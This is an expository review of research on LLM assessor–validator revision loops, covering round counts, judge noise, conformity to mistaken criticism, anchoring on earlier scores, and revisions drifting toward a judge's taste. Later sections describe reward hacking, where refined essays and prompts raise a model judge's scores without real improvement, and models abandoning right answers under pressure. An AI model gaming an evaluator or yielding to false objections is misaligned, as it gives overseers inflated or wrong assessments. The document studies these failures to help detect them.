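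Those topics have no reference labels. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied the probability that a model assigns to a statement, which is closer to a rating. Eight small open models gave probabilities for 45 statements, a mix of true, false and unsettled, and revised them after seeing another party's estimate. When the two estimates were at least 0.3 apart, between 4.7% and 24.2% of the revisions, depending on the model, moved away from the other party's estimate, which cannot happen under any averaging rule.

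Dhayalkar also had groups of 12 agents exchange estimates for eight rounds. On false statements, the average probability ended at 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B, so the same procedure led to opposite conclusions. Larger models differ too. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents followed DeGroot's averaging model closely, while Mistral Large agents fitted it worst. The averaging model therefore helps explain why a loop can converge on a wrong grade, but it can't predict which grade a particular pair of models will reach.

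### Passing on a later check

A wrong assessment can also pass unchanged if the validator's verdict varies between checks. Suppose the assessor keeps resubmitting the same wrong assessment, and each check independently has a 30% chance of passing it. The chance that it passes within three checks is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, so the validator would stop only 34% of such assessments, compared with 70% if it checked them once.

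Right assessments pass in fewer rounds than wrong ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 assessments, 800 are right, and each of those has a 90% chance of passing each check.

| Check | Right assessments accepted | Wrong assessments accepted | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| Second | 72 | 42 | 63% |
| Third | 7 | 29 | 20% |

Nothing changed between checks, so selection accounts for the whole decline and the extra rounds caused none of it. In this example the round count is still a useful warning, because an assessment that passes on the third check is probably wrong.

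Real checks are not independent in this way. A validator that always gives the same verdict on the same text would never accept an assessment it had sent back unless the assessment was changed, while one that remembers the exchange may become more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that models raised fewer objections after an earlier exchange of checking and repair. In *FormaTheoria*, the reviewer accepted 3 of 14 sections on the first review and 7 of the remaining 11 on the second. Better translations or a more lenient reviewer could explain that rise.

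### Three versions of every project

Giving every item the same number of rounds avoids this selection. Alexander did this with seven models, pairing each as writer with every model as grader, including itself, for 49 pairs with three runs each. In every run, the writer produced a data science project, with scripts to obtain and analyse data and a short paper. The grader scored it on 26 rubric items, and the writer revised it twice, using the scores, the comments and a report on whether the scripts had run. The models were revising projects rather than assessments, and some problems that revision can fix in a project, such as a script that crashes, don't occur in a grade.

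The mean score rose from 59% to 76%. Most of the gain came from the first revision, which added 13 percentage points, compared with 5 for the second. After the first revision, 105 of the 147 runs scored higher and 18 scored lower. After the second, 77 scored higher and 35 lower. About a third of the total rise occurred because fewer projects scored zero, usually for breaking a rule such as the ban on using generated data as evidence.

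To measure consistency, Alexander had each grader score the same final project three times. The three scores differed by almost 4 points on average. By that standard, 45% of the score changes after the first revision and 51% after the second were within the grader's own noise. In 35 of the 294 revisions, the writer changed no files, so any difference in those scores came from the grader or from rerunning the scripts.

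Random noise mostly cancels out over 147 runs, so it can't explain an average rise of 17 points. Noise would matter much more in a loop that stops once a score passes a threshold, because the same work could pass or be sent back by chance.

The rise does not measure the value of feedback either. With all seven writers included and each scored by the other six models, the average rose from 58% to 73% with feedback and to 65% without it, so nearly half the improvement occurred without comments. Alexander's figures of 78% with feedback and 74% without it leave out Claude Haiku 4.5, the writer that gained most. Haiku reached only 8% without feedback but 45% with it, because graders told it that its data were generated. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% with feedback and 93% without.

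The experiment also shows how a lenient validator could produce a low round count. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the submissions it graded, which left the writer with nothing to act on. In a loop that stops at acceptance, those projects would have passed immediately. Alexander later planted faults in a good project and had every model grade it. Gemini gave 100% to both the original and the version with a wrong headline result, while GPT-6 Sol lowered its score from 92% to 87%.

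### Items that took longer are different items

When revision stops once an assessment is accepted, difficult items are likely to go through more rounds. Assessments that took three rounds may therefore end up less accurate than those that took none, even if every round improved them. Results from medicine show that the model can also distort the comparison.

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had eight models write second opinions on 190 published hospital cases, in two formats. The opinions are close to assessments, since each gives a diagnosis and a plan with reasons. For each case, one model played up to five medical specialists and a moderator. The specialists voted on a shared report, and if any objected, the moderator considered the objections and could revise the report. The voting continued until everyone accepted the report, the moderator had no further changes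 or the specialists had completed five reviews. A final call then wrote the opinion.

The specialists accepted 39.6% of the 3,040 reports on the first review and eventually accepted 97.8%. A separate LLM judge, calibrated on physicians' ratings, scored the final opinions from 0 to 3. The table counts reviews, so a report with one review was never returned.

| Reviews completed | Opinions | Mean score | Scoring below 2 | Judged complexity of case |
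|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,214 | 2.525 | 5.1% | 2.148 |
| Two | 1,377 | 2.419 | 8.9% | 2.131 |
| Three or more | 449 | 2.438 | 7.3% | 2.158 |

Opinions that needed more reviews scored slightly lower. Case difficulty does not seem to explain this, because the judge rated the cases as almost equally complex in all three groups. The mix of models, however, differed greatly between the groups. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest scores, and its specialists accepted 81% of its first reports. Qwen3.5-27B's specialists unanimously rejected every first report, yet its final opinions averaged 2.45, slightly better than those of Qwen3-235B, whose specialists accepted 65% of first reports.

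The mix of models explains roughly a third of the difference. If every opinion had scored the average for its model and format, those that passed on the first review would have averaged about 2.48 and the rest about 2.45. The actual averages were about 2.53 and 2.42. The rest of the gap could have arisen because the first reports were weak and deserved their objections, because the cases were harder than their complexity ratings indicated, or because revision made the reports worse. Bokov and colleagues did not have the judge score the shared report before its first review, so their data can't separate these explanations. The judge's scores are also imprecise, differing from physicians' ratings by 0.78 points on average in validation.

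Among reports that went from a third review to a fourth, 29.7% of the specialists who had accepted the earlier version rejected the new one. Satisfying one reviewer's objection may have created a problem for another, which could also happen in grading when a validator checks many criteria.

It is fairer to compare different caps on the number of exchanges using the same items. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with relevance labels, which record whether a passage supports an answer to a search query. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B started from opposite labels, criticised each other's arguments and chose again until they agreed or reached the cap. If they still disagreed, another model call decided the label. On 700 items that experts had labelled, balanced accuracy was 90.0% with a cap of one exchange, 93.3% with two and 93.2% with three. Allowing a third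 exchange made the labels slightly more accurate for irrelevant passages and slightly less accurate for relevant ones.

The outputs in Ban and colleagues' study are assessments, but the two model copies debated as equals rather than one validating the other. Ban and colleagues also found that extra exchanges did not consistently reduce the share of agreements that were wrong. A high number of exchanges did, however, indicate harder items. The copies failed to agree within two exchanges on 3.5% of items, and on items of that kind a majority vote of three crowd workers reached 87.3% balanced accuracy, compared with 93.8% on the full test set.

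*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested one to five rounds of debate between Llama-3 and Gemma-2 and found the highest final accuracy, 79.7%, after one round. Llama-3's accuracy fell in longer debates, mainly because it sometimes stopped advancing the discussion. Whether scores rise or fall over several rounds can also depend on what information the validator is given. In Kumar and colleagues' three-round runs, an informed validator kept raising scores, while a blind one kept lowering them.

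### Does stopping mean that the work has improved?

Some models stop revising sooner than others. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared the work finished. No second model took part and the output was a set of instructions, so the experiment is evidence about when models stop revising but not about grading.

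Each model had nine runs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all of theirs, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o did so only once, and when Stroganov extended one of its runs to 101 versions, it still had not stopped. For some models, finishing depended on the task. Grok-4 finished in all six runs in which it had no goal or had to make itself happier, but in none of the three in which it had to create a better version of itself.

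To see whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov had five of the models answer the same test questions under an old prompt and its replacement. Each model then compared its two answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. A preference counted only if it held with the answers in both orders. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons, including some of changes made late in its longest run. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer in eight of 18 comparisons and the newer prompt's in three.

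Claude Opus's newer prompt did better in seven of ten comparisons. But most of the two Claude models' wins came from their first prompt, which replaced an empty one. Their later changes were better, worse and indistinguishable equally often. The models therefore lost little by stopping early, but their stopping was not evidence that the last change had helped. The model that wrote the prompts also judged each comparison, and it may have missed differences that people would notice.

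The 631 notes that the models wrote about their tests and decisions never mention that a difference between two versions might be noise. If validators behave similarly, some will keep requiring changes that make no difference, and the number of rounds will depend partly on which model does the checking.

Users of the Delphi method, a way of polling experts that the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, have long disagreed about what convergence means. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Over several rounds, their answers usually move closer together. Some organisers stop when a set share of the experts agree and present that agreement as the result. Critics reply that experts may move towards the group's median just because it is the median, and that those who disagree may drop out. Organisers can instead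 stop when answers no longer change and report any remaining disagreement. A revision loop between models could also stop at that point and send the disagreement to a person, instead of continuing until one model adopts the other's answer.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a statistical rule to control computing costs by ending a debate when a judge's score for agreement provides enough evidence of consensus. The paper states that the rule does not improve an answer by itself.

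### What a pipeline needs to log

Round counts are informative only if the log also keeps the first-pass assessment and every later version, with the validator's verdict and criticism of each. It also needs the model and prompt in each role and the reason the loop stopped. The software that ran *AI Consilium* recorded that reason. In 41 cases, the specialists still disagreed at the fifth review, and the moderator's last revision went forward without another vote. A reader who had only the count could not tell those reports from ones that passed on the fifth review.

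The possible causes of a high or low count call for different checks.

| Count | Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Good first-pass assessments | First-pass assessments match reference labels |
| Low | Lenient validator | Validator accepts assessments with planted errors |
| Low | Compliant assessor | Assessor changes right assessments after false returns |
| High | Hard item | Other pairs of models also take many rounds on it |
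| High | Stubborn assessor | Assessor resubmits wrong assessments with little or no change |
| High | Overly strict validator | Validator returns assessments that match reference labels |

Some of this evidence requires reference labels, but labeling a random sample is enough if it includes assessments that passed immediately. For each round count, the developer can then compare the accuracy of the first-pass assessments with that of the final versions. Both cover the same items, so item difficulty can't explain the change. Showing that the validator caused it still requires a no-report control.

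Two further tests need little extra work. The first is to submit some assessments to the validator twice without changes, to see how often its verdict varies. The second is to assign items at random to a cap of one, two or three rounds and compare each group's final accuracy, to see whether allowing more rounds is worthwhile.

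## Do models give way because the critic is right?

To tell persuasion from conformity, an experimenter has to include some deliberately wrong criticism and check whether the assessor gives way to it less often than to correct criticism.

That comparison can mislead on its own. Correct criticism goes to wrong assessments and mistaken criticism to right ones, and a model may change its wrong assessments more readily even without criticism. Suppose an assessor changes 60% of its wrong grades after correct criticism and 30% of its right grades after mistaken criticism. If it changes 45% of the wrong grades and 15% of the right ones in a no-report control, criticism added 15 percentage points in both cases, so the gap between 60% and 30% is not evidence that the assessor can tell good criticism from bad.

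Experimenters can also compare bare verdicts with verdicts that come with reasons. Reasons give the assessor something to check, so good ones should make correct criticism more effective and bad ones should make mistaken criticism easier to reject. Most of these experiments use answers to factual or exam questions, and only a few use ratings or labels.

### Changes that need no critic

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, copies of GPT-4o reconsidered disputed exam questions alone, with the other copies' answers, and with both those answers and the reasoning behind them. The table puts each of the 5,200 copy-question pairs in the first row that fits.

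| Response | Pairings | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 (37%) | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Stable alone, but adopted another copy's answer on seeing it | 960 (18%) | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Adopted another copy's answer only after reading the reasoning | 487 (9%) | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 (3%) | | | |
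| No change in any condition | 1,687 (32%) | | | |

More than a third of the answers changed when no other opinion was shown. Under those conditions, GPT-4o changed 45% of its wrong answers but only 24% of its right ones. A critic whose comments were useless could therefore have appeared to catch errors.

The 37% does not apply to every model or prompt. Under the same procedure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on its own, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Returning an answer to a model always implies a request to reconsider.

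Of the 3,277 answers that were stable alone, 29.3% gave way to another copy's bare answer. When at least one other copy had the right answer, copies with a wrong answer switched to a right one 33% of the time, after adjustment for how many others shared the copy's own answer. The matching rate for switches from right to wrong was 24%. The overall rates were 19% for wrong to right and 20% for right to wrong, but the 19% includes cases where no other copy had the right answer, which were about half of the wrong answers.

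Whether the critic's answer was correct therefore had a modest influence even without an argument, perhaps because GPT-4o could recognise a right answer it had missed. Some of the 29.3% is probably noise, because each copy reconsidered alone only once, and identical prompts produced different answers in 22.4% of comparisons on the science questions.

Exchanging full reasoning changed another 487 answers, about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 45.9% when the copies exchanged full reasoning and 42.2% when they reconsidered alone. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote of the five copies was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, although exchanging reasoning used 57% more tokens.

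### Wrong criticism with reasons attached

A second experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested the effect of bad reasons directly. The prompt assigned each model a correct earlier answer and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. The wrong answer stayed the same while its presentation varied. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
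|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that did not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models gave way most often to plausible false arguments. GPT-4o also gave way more often to text that merely resembled reasoning, while DeepSeek gave way less often. The rates overstate how often models give way in ordinary exchanges, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The false arguments were longer than the other messages, so length may explain some of their effect.

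The result suggests that a critic's mistaken objection is more dangerous when it comes with a detailed explanation, especially in grading, where the assessor can't check the explanation by redoing a calculation.

### What a model still computes after yielding

A model that adopts a critic's answer may still be working out its own. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of this in four open models, using questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, a model has to identify Spain, which the text never mentions, and then Madrid. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without reasons, and the model answered again.

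Ni and Zou searched for the unstated middle step inside the model. An LLM processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates the numbers at one layer into a ranking of the words the model is poised to produce. As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou checked whether a word for the middle step was among the top 100 in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They calculated how often it was and subtracted the same rate for an unrelated country or city, so a score of 0 means the two appeared equally often.

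They ran the test with the model's first answer visible and again with that answer hidden.

| Model | Yielded, first answer visible | Yielded, first answer hidden | Score after yielding, visible | Score after yielding, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

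When their first answer was hidden, all four models still represented their original premise more often than chance while stating the majority's answer. They could not have copied the premise from their earlier answer, so they must have computed it from the question. Their agreement with the peers was therefore weak evidence that the peers had changed the models' understanding of the question.

The probe does not establish that the models believed their original answer. A model can represent Spain because the question calls for it, whatever the model then concludes. A low score also does not show that the model was persuaded. When an instruction told the models which answer to give and offered no argument for it, the score fell almost to zero in three of them.

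Ni and Zou also tested whether the premise could still affect the answer by strengthening the middle step's signal inside models that had given way. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one again in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and in the other two models the intervention had no effect. They chose the most effective strength after seeing the results, so these numbers are probably inflated.

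The method suits facts with one known middle step, and the models recalled only 3% to 9% of the candidate facts well enough for the test. A grade usually rests on several judgements, and no single word identifies any of them. So although the experiment shows that a model can give way without abandoning its premise, developers can't use the method to find such cases in a grading log.

### The pull of a model's own answer

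Hiding one line of text caused Qwen3.5-4B's jump from 8% to 89%. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, examined the same effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told them a second LLM's answer and its accuracy. The researchers had made up the second LLM, so they could choose both its answer and its stated accuracy.

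When the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden from it and 39.2% of the time if that answer was shown. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information.

To judge whether the model gave way too easily, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with Bayes' rule. If the model's first answer has probability *p* of being right and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

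*p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

This is below one half exactly when *p* is smaller than *a*. A model should therefore switch only if the adviser is more likely than the model to be right. The table compares that rule with the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched half the time at a confidence of |
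|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so it should have no influence. Yet Gemma often gave up answers that were probably right when such an adviser disagreed. Overall, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far. The model gave much more weight to contradiction than to support, so it was not just deferring to the adviser.

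Showing Gemma its first answer counteracted this oversensitivity without removing it. Gemma still gave disagreement twice the proper weight after adjusting for the confidence boost from seeing its own answer, but the two errors partly cancelled out. Its confidence in its first answer after disagreement was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible.

The protection depended on whose answer the model was told it was seeing. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another LLM, Gemma changed its answer about equally often with the answer visible (33.2%) and hidden (31.3%). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*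 (2025) found that evaluator models' bias towards their earlier choices varied greatly with the prompt and with how much context they kept.

This may help explain why models made so many film ratings worse in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, where the instructions attributed each model's own earlier rating to another annotator. The assessor in a grading loop may likewise keep its first assessment within a single conversation but drop it if a new call attributes it to someone else.

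### When a judge sees an earlier verdict

A validator that checks a revision often sees the verdict on the previous version, and that verdict can influence the validator as criticism influences the assessor. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The models saw each text without any history, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4.

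The full history lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges, although the texts were identical. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. A validator that reacts like this could keep sending back a good revision because it had sent back the previous version.

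Giving some weight to an earlier score can be reasonable, because a real score is evidence of the work's quality. These scores were random, but the judges couldn't have known that. Even so, a second verdict that is influenced by the first is not an independent check. In one test on a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 responded almost identically to earlier scores between 1.0 and 3.9, so it wasn't treating them as evidence. On a summary, higher earlier scores did lead to higher new ones.

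Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels, using messages from advertising campaigns that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when it saw only the message, 23.0% when the prompt called the task a revision, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. On 219 other messages, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. It adopted the wrong label for 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly when it wasn't shown one.

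A warning to ignore the history prevented the loss of accuracy on those 219 messages. The researchers also tested the warning with numerical scores, but on only one summary. There it did not reduce the shift, and asking for step-by-step analysis made the shift larger. An earlier exchange can also make a validator more lenient, as it did in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment.

### When peers change both the answer and its rating

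Other people's opinions can affect both a model's answers and the evaluation of those answers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four open models write short answers to factual questions, then answer again after reading statements from six invented people. A classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported a particular wrong claim. On questions about common misconceptions, the estimate averaged 14.2% when the models answered again without reading any statements, 9.0% when all six people were right and 32.6% when all six were wrong.

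Guerra and colleagues conclude that wrong peers mislead models more than correct peers help them. This is true in percentage points, but support for the wrong claim had much more room to rise than to fall. Correct peers removed 37% of the existing support, while wrong peers produced 21% of the possible increase. The finding is therefore compatible with GPT-4o's tendency to adopt right answers somewhat more readily than wrong ones.

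Six models then rated the same final answers from 1 to 5, with and without the peers' statements. Seeing the statements raised Mistral-7B's ratings when the peers were all correct and lowered them when the peers were all wrong. The effect was the opposite for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, and there was almost no effect for Qwen2.5-7B on this set of questions. The analysis did not check whether each answer agreed with the peers, so it doesn't show whether a model was following them or reacting against them.

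If the judge that measures a loop's success also reads the exchange between assessor and validator, its ratings may change because of the exchange rather than the work. The choice of judge then matters a great deal. Even without the statements, the four open judges agreed little when rating the same answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235.

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an arrangement closer to an assessor and validator. One model scored two responses to the same prompt and explained its preference. A critic that had been encouraged to disagree then commented and gave its own verdict, and the first model kept or revised its scores. This continued for three rounds. To measure bias, they repeated the process after a change that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the responses, lengthening one, or adding a claim that most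 people preferred one.

Criticism made the verdicts less stable. On one set of responses, DeepSeek-V3 judging alone reached the same verdict after a swap 82% of the time. When another copy of the model acted as critic, the rate fell to about 72% after one round and stayed there for the next two. Stability fell after the first round for every combination of judge and critic, and for all four kinds of change.

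Ma and colleagues interpret this as growing bias, but their measure also falls if verdicts become more random, and it does not track accuracy. It compares the first verdict with later ones, so it also includes any changes that reconsidering alone would have caused.

The critic's weaknesses seem to matter. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict 79% of the time after the responses were swapped. With an ordinary copy of itself as critic, that figure fell to 65% by the third round. With a critic that the researchers had modified to ignore the order of the responses, it was 82% to 83%. Better criticism may therefore have changed the result, although the modified critic was also a different model.

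### Models that resist correct feedback

Models can also fail to change when they should. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten further attempts at problems they had answered wrongly. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The researchers masked the final answer whenever it appeared in the feedback. They sent back only wrong answers, so revision could not damage correct ones.

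Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. On competition maths, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. Two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved some of the problems. A model classified these failures and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to the solver not following clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications.

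Correct feedback helped much more when it included reasons. Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the competition problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 percentage points more than when it learned only that each answer was wrong. Together with the effect of the wrong peers' arguments, this suggests that giving reasons makes criticism more helpful to the assessor when the validator is right and more harmful when it is wrong.

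Some of what Jiang and colleagues call resistance may be inability. A model can accept that its multiplication is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. No model got more than 20% of the answers right on an unfamiliar form of multiplication with base-16 rules. But inability can't explain why models often kept returning to the same one or two choices on multiple-choice questions, where they could have crossed off each rejected option. Results improved when 25 new answers were drawn and those already rejected were discarded, but remained below the target.

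Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's initial confidence and its final accuracy, whereas Kumaran and colleagues found that confident answers were much less likely to change. Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's certainty over every word of a worked answer, while Kumaran and colleagues measured its certainty about a single choice between two options. The tasks also differed, because Gemma could tell from the second model's disagreement which option to pick, while a maths solver still had to find the right answer.

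A grader is in a position more like Gemma's. It can satisfy an objection by changing one digit, whether or not it has found anything wrong. So the fact that models resist objections on hard maths problems, as Tanveer's solver resisted false rejections in self-review, is little reassurance that a grader will keep a correct grade when challenged.

### Which features of a loop push each way

A model is usually less likely to change its first answer when it can see that answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, yielding more often with its answer in view. Developers could test prompts with and without the first answer on the same labelled items, since including it takes little extra work.

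Models tend to give way more often when told that the critic is reliable. Gemma switched more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose, which is reasonable if the figure is true. In a pipeline, however, a prompt may call the validator an expert even though nobody has measured its accuracy. Job titles had a much smaller effect in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues. Calling one of the six people a team leader or research director lowered the ratings of the resulting answers by only 0.03 to 0.04 points, while attributing the same content to named people lowered them by 0.07 to 0.15.

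The number of critics matters too. The yielding rates in Ni and Zou's table come from tests with three peers who all agreed. When the first answer was visible, a single peer moved the models on at most 10% of questions. A loop usually has one validator, so the rates for unanimous groups probably overstate how often one bare objection from it would change the answer, although a validator can object more than once.

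Later returns repair fewer wrong assessments but still put right ones at risk. Jiang and colleagues found that, for wrong answers, most of the benefit came in the first few attempts. For right assessments, suppose each false return has a one-in-six chance of making the assessor abandon a right grade. The chance that this happens at least once in three false returns is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%. The true figure may be lower, because assessments that survive the first return are likely to be the ones the model is most confident about.

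Telling a model to resist pressure does not solve the problem. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, the researchers predicted which copies of GPT-4o were most likely to adopt another copy's answer and told those copies to judge independently. Among those copies, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve. The prediction identified which answers were likely to change, but not whether changing them would help.

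## Does revision pull the work towards the validator's taste?

An assessor that accepts one mistaken objection spoils one assessment. If the validator makes the same kind of mistaken objection throughout a batch and the assessor keeps accepting it, the errors will all be in the same direction. A validator's taste is any consistent preference, such as for low grades or a certain style of explanation, that is unrelated to whether the assessment is right.

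A loop can favour the validator's taste even if the assessor knows nothing about it. Suppose the right grade for an essay is 7, and whenever the assessor grades it, it gives a 6 a quarter of the time, a 7 half the time and an 8 a quarter of the time. A strict validator accepts a 6 with probability 0.9, a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.3. After each return the assessor simply grades the essay afresh, until the validator accepts. If *p*(*s*) is the chance that the assessor gives grade *s*, and *a*(*s*) the chance that the validator accepts it, then

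chance that the final grade is *s* = *p*(*s*)·*a*(*s*) ÷ (sum of *p*·*a* over all grades).

The final grade is 6 in 37.5% of cases, 7 in 50% and 8 in 12.5%. The average falls from 7 to 6.75, although the assessor grades exactly as it did before. The effect can be stronger if the assessor also receives criticism that specifies what to change.

Revision can pull work towards the validator's taste without either model being trained. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes how a system can exploit an evaluator's mistakes through training, selection among finished outputs, or revision of a prompt. Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), covers loops in which one model rewrites prompts and another grades the changes. The rewriting model retains the grader's objections between attempts, and Wahi warns that it can therefore "converge on the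 grader rather than on the task".

Most of the evidence comes from revised documents, which offer far more ways to please a judge than a grade does.

### Essays that impressed only their own judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers took 23 personal essays written by people for college applications and had a model revise each one five times, running the experiment with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Before each revision, a second copy of the same model scored the essay from 1 to 10 on conventions, depth, details and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. Human annotators with a background in the humanities then scored every version under the same rubric. Three annotators scored each version,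 and nobody scored two versions from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell at the end. Both kept rising only for conventions (grammar and punctuation). On the other criteria, human scores stopped improving after one revision or dropped in the last few.

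One of the published examples is a student's essay about leading a school choral speaking team. After the first revision, the judge scored the essay 7 for depth, and its feedback included a question about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The author model replaced some words with grander ones, such as "torrential" for "heavy" rain, and added two closing sentences about how the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership. The depth score rose to 9. In the next round the author model returned the same text, but the judge lowered the depth score to 8 and the details score from 9 to 7.

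Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies share blind spots and drift towards essays that both misjudge. This is probably not the full explanation, because when they had a fresh copy of the judge score each essay on its own, with no record of the exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had come to suit GPT-3.5's taste, the fresh copy should have scored them highly too. The exchange itself seems to have made the judge more lenient, as an earlier round of checking and repair did with Mazaheri and Mazaheri's models.

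The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also depended on whether each of the two roles was shown one or three earlier rounds. When both were shown the same number, the judge's scores clearly exceeded the human ones, and by more with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This is puzzling because the judge still had access to earlier rounds in those runs, so that access cannot be the whole cause. However, with only 23 essays per arrangement, a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

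GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less, and the human scores for its later essays rose too. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to the problem, although two models from one company are weak evidence. A developer can at least start a new conversation for every check, which is easy to do.

### Patent drafts and one attorney

The judge in *Vibe Patenting* had no such shared history. It scored every patent draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities, in five separate runs, and the drafting model received its report. In the comparison described earlier, the drafting model had little time to reason, and drafts reached 6.71 with the report and 6.33 without it. With more reasoning, drafts rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the report and to 6.73 without it. The drafting model could therefore achieve about 70% of the gain without the report when it had little time to reason, and half of the gain when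 it reasoned more.

The rest of the gain could come from better patents or from a closer fit to the judge's rubric. *Vibe Patenting* checks the judge by comparing its scores with a professional patent attorney's on 22 matched drafts. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

| Quality | Judge's average minus attorney's | Correlation |
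|---|---|---|
| Figures | +2.61 | 0.83 |
| Disclosure (how fully the draft describes the invention) | +3.41 | 0.62 |
| Readiness for filing | +1.57 | 0.21 |
| Strength of the claims | +0.06 | 0.10 |
| Resistance to legal challenge | +1.58 | 0.04 |
| Overall | +1.85 | 0.72 |

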